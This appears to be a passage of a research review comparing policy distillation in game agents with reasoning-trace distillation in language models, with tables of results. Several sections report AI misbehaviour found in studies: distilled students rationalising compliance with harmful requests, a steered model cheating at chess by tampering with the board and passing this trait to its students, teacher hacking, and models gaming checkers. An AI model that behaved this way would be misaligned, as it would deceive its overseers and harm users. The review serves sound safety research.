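Reinforcement learning and more supervised training were each applied to the same model, which had already received some supervised training. In the text version of the card game, reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule from 11.5 to 15.0 per cent, while more supervised training lowered it to 3.4 per cent. In text navigation, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, while more supervised training lowered it to 1.3 per cent.

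The gain in the card game was small and depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. The improvement was about half a point with one check and six points with ten. Reinforcement learning also failed to correct a model that kept applying the old rule after too much supervised training.

The supervised model ignored a stated rule much as the CoinRun agents ignored the coin. Neither the rule nor the coin's position varied during training, so the networks had no need to learn to use them. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the apparent failure of supervised training to fixed prompts. With varied instructions and worked reasoning in the training data, supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's tests. A little variety in the coin's position also helped the CoinRun agents.

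### From mathematics to other subjects

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that Chu and colleagues' supervised examples contained no long reasoning traces. The Chu results therefore provide little evidence about fine-tuning on traces. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested such fine-tuning more directly. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on traces from the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct answers, and another by reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems. The table gives average scores in per cent.

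| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Trace fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Fine-tuning on traces improved reasoning outside mathematics overall but damaged simpler abilities. The score on an instruction-following test fell from 69.2 to 42.3. (The paper gives 60.0 for reinforcement learning on reasoning outside mathematics, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

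Ren and colleagues found that much of this damage can be temporary. They trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics traces, again from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, they saw the pattern Huan and colleagues had reported. Over eight passes, several scores outside mathematics first fell, then recovered and rose above their starting level. The next table gives the final scores for four kinds of training data.

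| Training data | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Traces from a number game | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its traces contain a lot of trial, checking and backtracking but little other mathematics. Training on them still nearly tripled the AIME score, which is good evidence that a student can learn to check its work, and not just where the word "wait" tends to appear in a trace.

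The student may not have got this ability entirely from its teacher. Its base model may have learned such procedures from human text, and training on the traces may have made it use them more often. Training on the Countdown traces raised the AIME score of another base model, InternLM2.5-20B, only from 1.7 to 2.3. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough prior knowledge before it can reuse these procedures on other tasks.

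### Copying a reinforcement-trained twin

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared a student with a teacher trained by reinforcement learning on the same problems, which neither of these experiments does. Their work is therefore the closest parallel to the game experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then trained the original Qwen2.5-7B on the resulting model's traces.

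Trained on one correct trace for each of 14,512 problems, the student averaged 51.3 per cent in mathematics, compared with the teacher's 50.9. It was worse than the teacher on average at general reasoning. It scored 19.4 on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, compared with the teacher's 45.7, but did better on a planning test.

The student had seen far less material than the teacher, which had made eight attempts at each problem during training. Hou and colleagues therefore gave the student more traces. With about 39,000 correct traces, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, the student came close to the teacher in general reasoning. When they added about 98,000 traces with wrong answers, it matched or beat the teacher. In this experiment, the loss of robustness came from having too few traces rather than from imitation itself.

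This differs from the Procgen results, where ten times as many recordings from the same levels barely narrowed the clones' generalisation gap. This may be because a mathematics problem can be solved in many ways, so more traces of the same problem can still add variety. Hou and colleagues used a language model to label the traces and identified 138 solution methods. Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and students trained on them used those methods more often in other subjects. However, the researchers counted a method only if it appeared at least 100 times, and more methods will reach that threshold in a dataset eight times as large, even if the mix of methods stays the same.

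They also prove a version of this explanation for a one-layer transformer, where each question can be solved by K methods. On new problems that require a particular method, the student is almost always right if that method makes up at least 1/log K of its training data, and right at most half the time if it makes up no more than 1/K. The proof doesn't cover students of a model trained with reinforcement learning in this setting, because it assumes that one method dominates the recordings, and they also show that such a model uses all K methods about equally.

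Part of the original gap may also be due to the form of the answers. A student trained on traces from the stronger Qwen3-14B scored 1.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Most questions on that test have ten options, so guessing would score about 10 per cent. The student therefore probably failed to give most of its answers in a form the test could score.

### How small can a student be?

The title of a 2025 paper, *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, describes a problem that Rusu and colleagues mostly didn't have with Atari. On average, their students kept most of the teacher's score with 4 per cent of its parameters. Ren and colleagues' smallest student had 1.7 billion parameters, about 5 per cent of its teacher's, and training on the mathematics traces barely changed its scores on any test, including mathematics. It also kept writing very long answers, which larger students stopped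 doing as they improved. Ren and colleagues conclude that weak models tend to imitate the length of the reasoning without learning the procedures behind it.

An Atari student has to learn one game, while a language model needs broad knowledge to make use of a reasoning trace. But a student's size isn't its only limit. DeepSeek's smallest student has about 0.2 per cent as many parameters as R1, yet it solved more than a quarter of the AIME 2024 problems. It was trained on roughly 40 times as many examples as Ren and colleagues' student and started from a model specialised in mathematics.

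In on-policy distillation, a small student may also be unable to combine everything the teacher asks for. Hong and colleagues treat the disagreement at each position as a request to change the student's weights. They measure how well the requested changes g fit together:

coherence = ‖average of g‖² / average of ‖g‖²

Two equally large changes have a coherence of 1 if they point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they point in opposite directions. This measure helped distinguish students that improved under a reinforcement-trained teacher of their own size from those that stalled under a larger one.

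Armandpour and colleagues also compared larger teachers with self-distillation. On yes-or-no reading questions, the larger teachers' scores agreed better with what led to correct answers for a student with 1.7 billion parameters, but not for one with 0.6 billion. The researchers suspect that a student benefits only from guidance it can follow.

### Do students still refuse harmful requests?

Safety tests often measure an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports rates of 54 to 80 per cent on four tests for DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter student, before any added safety training.

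These rates are high, but they don't show that the student inherited a weakness from R1. To find the cause, researchers have to run the same tests on the student, its teacher and its starting model. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), which tests all six students, lists their starting models as instruction-tuned. Such models normally refuse some harmful requests, so distillation could have weakened an existing safeguard. An earlier version of R1 generated the traces, and R1 then had more reinforcement learning, so the students may lack whatever it learned in that stage.

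Ren and colleagues controlled for the starting model by measuring attack success on three base models before and after training on mathematics traces. It rose substantially in all three. Training on the same solutions without the reasoning caused a much smaller rise, so the reasoning seems to be responsible. The training data contained only mathematics, so the students could not have copied harmful answers from it. Instead, they produced reasons to comply, such as that a request was for educational purposes. Such rationalisations appeared in 67 per cent of responses after training on traces, 31 per cent after training on solutions alone, and 6 per cent before training.

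Ren and colleagues suggest that the traces taught persistence. A student that learns to look for a way around every obstacle may treat its own refusal as another obstacle. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. Their comparison shows that training on the traces caused the change. To call it inherited, we would also need to know whether Qwen3-32B, which wrote the traces, rationalises in the same way.

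Distillation can also make a student safer. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, a 7-billion-parameter student became much harder to attack after training on safety analyses written by DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model. Training the student on its own analyses helped only a little.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Hinton and colleagues trained a student that learned to recognise threes without seeing one. Language models show a related effect called subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from seemingly unrelated data. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and others prompted a teacher to prefer owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too, but only if it shared the teacher's base model.

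Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more complex traits can pass on in this way:

| Trait | Starting model | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to cheat at chess | 10.9% | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |
| Counts letters correctly | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answers in French if the prompt contains a female name | – | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Predicts a random network's outputs (share of variation explained) | – | 38% | 92% |

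In the chess test, the model plays against an engine and can win only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board position. The researchers made Qwen3.6-27B cheat by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. This teacher wrote 100,000 number sequences, and three students learned to match its probabilities for each token. The students then tried to cheat in 50 to 62.5 per cent of episodes.

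Two comparisons show that most of this tendency came from the teacher. The starting model cheated in only 10.9 per cent of episodes, and students trained on numbers from a normal or randomly steered teacher did so in at most 7.3 per cent, so training on numbers doesn't cause cheating by itself. But the teacher hadn't learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, and the students were tested in the same game as their teacher, so they may have inherited a habit of tampering with this kind of game rather than a general aim of winning by any means.

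The training signal also mattered. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities could partly predict the random network, while the predictions of a student trained only on the teacher's written words explained none of the variation. The French rule could be learned from written numbers alone, but this took 50 times as many examples. Letter counting could be learned from ordinary written answers, perhaps because the student could already count letters to some extent. These results fit the difference between policy distillation and behaviour cloning.

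Letter counting did not pass from Qwen to Nemotron, a model from another family, which scored 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 for a control. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to explain the behaviour of DeepSeek's six small students, which started from Qwen and Llama models rather than from R1's base model. It is more of a concern when a student learns the probabilities of a teacher that started from the same weights, as with JustRL-1.5B. A student with a different base model can still imitate traits that are visible in the teacher's traces.

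### Flaws the teacher doesn't show

A student can also develop bad behaviour that its teacher doesn't have. Tiapkin and others (2025) call it "teacher hacking" when a student exploits its teacher's flaws. On-policy distillation seems vulnerable to this because the teacher scores text it would not have written itself.

Once a student has repeated a phrase a few times, almost any language model will assign a high probability to another repetition. If the teacher gives the next repeated token a probability of 99 per cent and the student gives it 60 per cent, the student's reward for producing it is ln(0.99/0.60), or +0.50. Training then makes the student more likely to keep repeating, even though the teacher would rarely have started a loop.

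*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that in an experiment with JustRL, the student's accuracy rose by 16.2 points and its behaviour closely matched the teacher's. In another experiment, with Qwen3-4B, the student ended up producing a narrow range of pathological answers. The researchers took a fixed set of answers and compared how the trained student scored the tenth that the teacher preferred most and the tenth that the teacher preferred least. They conclude that the student had learned the teacher's preferences, but that these favoured some bad answers.

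Student-driven training, in which the student practises on its own mistakes, may make those mistakes worse if the teacher can't tell the student how to recover from them. DAgger worked for the racing kart because the human teacher knew how to steer back from the edge of the track.

### Tracing an aim to its source

Researchers could test whether students inherit a teacher's aim by using reinforcement learning to train two teachers on the same task, one with cheating rewarded and the other with cheating blocked. They would remove all signs of cheating from both teachers' traces, then train students on those traces, some starting from the teachers' base model and others from a different one.

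If only the cheating teacher's students cheated, they would have inherited the disposition. If both teachers' students cheated equally often, the cause would be the base model or the training process. To distinguish an aim from a habit, the researchers would then block the teacher's method of cheating and leave another one open. A student that looked for the other method would be pursuing the reward, while one that kept trying the blocked method would only have learned a habit.

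## Where does the comparison between game agents and language models break down?

The comparison is weakest on two points. Most game students started from random weights, while a student language model starts out already trained and may already have much of the skill it seems to learn. This mainly limits conclusions about robustness. A game also has one known score, while nobody can write down everything a language model should aim for, which limits conclusions about goal pursuit. Training signal, visible reasoning, coverage and environment also differ, but these differences matter less.

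### What the student already knows

Rusu and colleagues' students began as untrained networks, so they learned everything they knew about Breakout from the teacher's play. A pretrained language model can improve after training on very little of its teacher's work. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent. Training on all 59,000 traces they had collected raised it to only 53.3 per cent, one more problem out of 30. They suggest that the model had already learned to reason from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning just activated the ability.

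Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, tested this explanation. They trained the same model on 817 examples, and it scored 57.1 per cent on AIME 2024. Then they trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same examples. This older model has the same design and number of parameters, but its pretraining data was poorer, especially in mathematics and programming. It scored 10.0 per cent. The two models differ in more than their knowledge of mathematics, but this is strong evidence that the result depends on what the student knew beforehand.

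Other small experiments fit this pattern. *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025) reports that 1,000 traces from a logic puzzle improved a 3-billion-parameter model in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained several models on 800 examples from a later version of the LIMO data. Some scored up to 2.6 times as high as before, while others of similar size and starting accuracy got much worse. The models that got worse had assigned very low probabilities to words such as "Wait" where they appeared in the traces.

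However, activation can't explain everything that distillation adds. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorted the AIME 2024 problems into four levels of difficulty. Training on about 1,000 traces raised accuracy on medium problems from roughly 10 to 90 per cent, whatever branch of mathematics the traces covered. On hard problems, students trained on that many traces reached only about 25 per cent. Accuracy on hard problems rose with the logarithm of the number of traces and levelled off near 65 per cent, even for students trained on about a million. The medium result is partly due to the sorting, which was based on how well existing models did, including two trained on the s1 and LIMO questions. But new students trained on random selections of traces also solved the medium problems.

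On one hard problem, training on a small dataset gave a student model a workable method but not the ability to carry it out reliably. Sun and colleagues split the problem into four steps and gave each one separately to the student, which had been trained on s1's questions with traces from DeepSeek-R1. It succeeded on 100, 100, 87.5 and 37.5 per cent of attempts. Multiplying these rates gives a 33 per cent chance of completing all four steps, close to the 37.5 per cent it achieved on the whole problem.

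More data also helps when the task needs specialist knowledge. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) found that scores on a mixture of knowledge and reasoning tasks were still rising at 500,000 traces. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), increasing the number of chemistry traces from 50,000 to 360,000 raised the score on the trained task from 19.3 to 32.5. Scores on other tasks stayed the same or fell slightly.

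Muennighoff and colleagues also claimed that s1's accuracy rises when it reasons for longer. They lengthened its reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which raised its AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7. But *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found the same relation between length and accuracy in undistilled models. The relation came mainly from cutting reasoning short, which lowers the score, so it is poor evidence of what s1 learned from its teacher.

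The language student's pretraining weakens the comparison most for the Procgen results. A clone trained on 200 levels can draw only on those levels when it plays a new one, while a language student can also draw on its pretraining. The game results therefore probably overstate how much robustness a capable language student loses. Ye and colleagues trained their student on no Chinese problems, yet its score on a Chinese-language mathematics competition rose from 27.3 to 75.4 per cent. Gato is the nearest precedent among the game agents, because it learned to stack new blocks from a few demonstrations after training on related tasks.

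The student's head start from pretraining makes it harder to tell where a goal it shares with its teacher came from. If both flatter the user, the student may have copied this from the teacher, or both may have learned it from human text.

### Sampled text instead of probabilities

In trace fine-tuning, the student learns from the tokens the teacher wrote but not from the probabilities of the alternatives. The Atari experiments give a rough idea of how much this matters, because Rusu and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's best action alone. Over four games, these students averaged 102 per cent of their teachers' scores by geometric mean, compared with 111 per cent for students that learned the probabilities. When one student learned three games, the figures were 105 and 117 per cent. Most students therefore performed well without the probabilities, but the Breakout student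 did much worse without them.

More information could be lost in language, where a teacher chooses among many more tokens and often has several good ways to continue. On-policy distillation restores some of this information, but often only for the token the student wrote. Zhang points out that a negative score makes that token less likely but doesn't show which token should replace it. The Atari students that learned the teacher's probabilities had a target for every action, so their results slightly overstate how well distillation would work for language students.

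Filtering traces for correct answers seems to make little difference, although it should have the opposite effect because it gives the student information about success that the Atari students, trained without rewards, never received. An automatic grader judged only 53.6 per cent of the s1 answers correct, but the student still improved a great deal. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained one student entirely on traces with wrong answers. It averaged 63.1 per cent on four mathematics tests, compared with 66.3 for a student trained on correct traces and 56.7 for the model before training.

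The filter also can't distinguish between aims that lead to the same answer, so it passes both a trace that solves the problem and one that reaches the right number by guessing what the checker will accept. Subliminal learning worked better with probabilities than with sampled text, so results from games may overstate how much of a teacher's unstated disposition a student picks up from traces.

### Reasoning the student can read

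A student model trained on Pong learns to copy the teacher's moves, but its training data doesn't show how the teacher predicted where the ball would go. Feature regression came closest to providing this information, by training the student's internal features to predict the teacher's. A student language model trains on intermediate steps written out in words, so it may learn more of the teacher's procedure than a game-playing student could.

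To find out which parts of a trace a student learns from, Li and colleagues damaged 4,618 correct traces in various ways and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The table shows average percentage scores on the four mathematics tests.

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Undamaged | 66.3 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
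| All sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5 |

They conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. The student trained entirely on random digits shows that this conclusion goes too far. When 70 per cent of the digits are replaced with random ones from 0 to 9, the right digit still appears in 37 per cent of places and each wrong one in 7 per cent. A student that learns these proportions still gives the right digit the highest probability. When all the digits are random, each has a probability of 10 per cent, so the student can't learn which is right. Unlike random errors, consistent ones can't average out, as Spigler found with his damaged Atari teachers.

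The results for structure are more convincing. When Li and colleagues deleted two-thirds of the steps from the traces, the student used words such as "wait" 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but its average score fell to 53.5. It had learned to sound like a reasoning model without reasoning any better, which suggests that coherent traces teach something beyond vocabulary.

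Kim and colleagues tested whether expressions of doubt matter by training models on 800 correct solutions that the models themselves had written when told not to show uncertainty. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model then solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, down from 24. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose student lost only about three points when they removed sentences with "wait" and similar words from its training data. But Li and colleagues left much of the surrounding checking in place, while Kim and colleagues' instruction may have suppressed it, so the checking probably matters more than the words that introduce it.

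A trace can help a model reach the answer without accurately describing how it got there. Kim and colleagues cite two studies that suggest caution. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) found that "Wait" tends to appear when the model is unsure of the next token and is only weakly related to better performance. Liu and others (2025) found that apparent self-reflection often turns into repetition. Kim and colleagues also looked at cases where a model corrected itself although no error was visible. For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, the preceding reasoning was wrong in only 24 per cent of these cases.

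Yet such doubts can change the result even when the model didn't write them. Kim and colleagues cut off failed solutions by two base models, inserted a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the models continue. About 15 per cent of the failed solutions then reached the right answer. None of these experiments directly tests whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation behind the answer. One such test is to put a misleading hint in the prompt and, if the answer follows the hint, check whether the trace mentions it.

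A student can therefore probably learn more of a teacher's procedure than game results suggest. Game results also provide little evidence about whether a student would adopt an aim that its teacher writes down, because game teachers write nothing. And if an aim affects the teacher's answers but never appears in its traces, reading the traces won't reveal it.

### A thousand games or a thousand problems

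Rusu and colleagues' single-game students each learned from 500 hours of play, or about 27 million decisions. An episode lasted at most half an hour, so each student saw at least a thousand episodes. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the 1,000 traces in s1 average 5,058 tokens and the 817 in LIMO average 7,126. The two datasets total about 5.1 million and 5.8 million tokens, respectively, with only one trace for each problem.

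Larger trace datasets contain more decisions than the Atari recordings. If all of DeepSeek's 600,000 reasoning examples were as long as its mathematics examples, they would contain about 3.7 billion tokens. But those tokens are spread over many problems. An Atari student could see its teacher respond to nearly the same screen many times, including after random moves. A language student may see only one or a few solutions to a problem, and seldom sees what the teacher would have done after a different first step. We should therefore expect trace fine-tuning to work less well than teacher-driven distillation did on Atari.

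Two features of reasoning traces partly make up for this. First, the traces cover varied problems. Mediratta and colleagues found that clones did better on new Procgen levels when the same number of recorded steps covered more levels. Second, the traces show the teacher recovering from its own mistakes, which recordings of a careful driver rarely do. Kim and colleagues counted how often models left a wrong path and went on to reach the correct answer. The ordinary models each did so at most 44 times in 4,800 answers, while DeepSeek's 7- and 32-billion-parameter students did so 731 and 680 times.

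Varied training data helps a student learn the intended goal only if some of it calls for different behavior under that goal than under the alternatives. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000 training levels, but the coin was always in the same place, so the levels could not separate the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching that place. Likewise, if a checker always accepts the right answer and nothing else, a million mathematics problems won't separate a model whose goal is to be right from one whose goal is to pass the checker.

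### Text that nothing contradicts

After every move in Pong, the emulator returns a screen showing the actual positions of the ball and paddles, so a student that makes a mistake at least receives the result as input. In a single-turn reasoning trace, the student's only input is the problem and the text it has already written. If it writes that 7 × 8 is 54, it receives no outside evidence of the error, and the following steps may all depend on 54.

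Kim and colleagues found that this kind of drift is common in models without reasoning training. Between 50 and 83 per cent of these models' wrong answers degenerated into repetition, invented facts, a change of topic or similar problems, often without an obvious error that could have prompted a correction. But in text, unlike in most games, the student can go back and redo a step. In Ross and colleagues' terms, the cost u of a mistake is small if the student notices it, but a mistake it misses may ruin the whole answer. Results from games therefore underestimate the harm from unnoticed errors and overestimate the harm from errors the student can find by checking.

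Kim and colleagues prove that expressing doubt can make up for the lack of outside information, given a strong assumption. Let H₀ be the model's initial uncertainty about the answer and η the level it needs to reach. Suppose that, until then, the model expresses doubt with probability at least ρ at each step, and that each doubt reduces the uncertainty by at least δ. Then

expected number of steps ≤ (H₀ − η) / (ρδ)

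If the model has to remove 2 bits of uncertainty, expresses doubt about 1 per cent of its steps and gains 0.1 bits from each doubt, it needs at most 2,000 steps on average. The proof assumes that every doubt is informative, which is itself in question. The bound does not apply to a model that keeps expressing doubt about correct steps or repeats itself.

Tools make language models more like game agents. When a model runs a program or searches a database, the result can contradict what it has written. Kim and colleagues expect this to reduce the model's need to express doubt, but leave the test to future work. Sun and colleagues found that a model that used Python got past the 65 per cent plateau on hard problems, as did one trained by reinforcement learning, though these models also differed in their training. Tools also let a model make mistakes it may not be able to undo, such as deleting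 a file. Game results about recovery and compounding errors therefore apply more directly to agents that use tools over many turns than to models that solve a problem in a single turn.

### One score or many aims

Langosco and colleagues knew what to change in CoinRun because only collecting the coin earned a reward. Language models are harder to test. Suppose reinforcement learning rewards a model for writing programs that pass a set of tests. The model could learn to write programs that work, to pass whatever tests it is given, to please the person who reads the code or to finish as quickly as possible. Researchers need situations that separate each of these aims from the others, and they may also have missed the aim the model actually has. MacDermott and colleagues' measure doesn't solve this problem, because it can't separate aims that would produce the same behaviour in the situations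 tested.

Even in a game, knowing the reward isn't enough to identify an agent's goal, since the CoinRun agents were trained on a known reward and learned a different goal. But knowing the reward does suggest which object to move when testing what an agent has learned. Results from games therefore make checking whether a student language model shares its teacher's goal look easier than it is.

A teacher's training may leave some evidence of what its reward favoured. Feng and colleagues use a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty of weight β for departing from the starting model. If training reaches the best possible policy under that penalty, then for two answers A and B to the same prompt,

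reward(A) − reward(B) = β [log(p_after(A) / p_before(A)) − log(p_after(B) / p_before(B))]

Suppose training doubled the probability of answer A and cut that of answer B to a quarter. The reward for A was then higher than the reward for B by β ln 8, or about 2.1β. Researchers could use this to compare the rewards for honest answers and for answers that exploit a checker, even if the developer never published the reward. But they usually won't know β, and training may stop well short of the best policy. The formula also describes only what training favoured, and the model may optimize for something else when circumstances change.

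### Which differences matter most?

The table ranks the six differences by how much they limit the comparison, with 1 as the most serious. A difference ranks higher if it has a large effect and no game experiment has varied it.

| Difference | Game result it weakens | Likely error in applying that result to language models | Rank for robustness | Rank for goal pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Clones play worse than their teachers on new Procgen levels | Too pessimistic for capable students | 1 | 2 |
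| Environment | Atari students do well on recordings of their teachers | Too optimistic when errors go unnoticed | 2 | 6 |
| Visible reasoning | A student can match its teacher's actions without its procedure | Too pessimistic about learning procedures | 3 | 3 |
| Coverage | Atari students match teachers they have watched for hundreds of hours | Too optimistic for trace fine-tuning | 4 | 4 |
| Signal | Students given full probabilities match their teachers | Slightly too optimistic | 5 | 5 |
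| Objective | Moving the coin separates a coin-seeking agent from one that runs right | Too optimistic about identifying aims | 6 | 1 |

For robustness, the difference in starting point matters most, because two models of the same size scored very differently after training on the LIMO examples. The difference in environment matters next, because the game students always received accurate information about their situation. Coverage and signal matter less because researchers have varied both in games, so one can choose the game experiment that best matches the language model. The difference in objective hardly matters, because a mathematics test also has a clear score.

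For goal pursuit, the difference in objective ranks first because researchers can't test for an aim they haven't thought of. The starting point ranks second, though comparing a student with its base model can reduce its effect. Visible reasoning ranks third because it gives a teacher a way to pass on an aim that isn't available to game agents. The environment ranks last because researchers can change a prompt to separate two aims, much as they change a game level. The top rank in each column is fairly secure, but the order in the middle is a matter of judgement.
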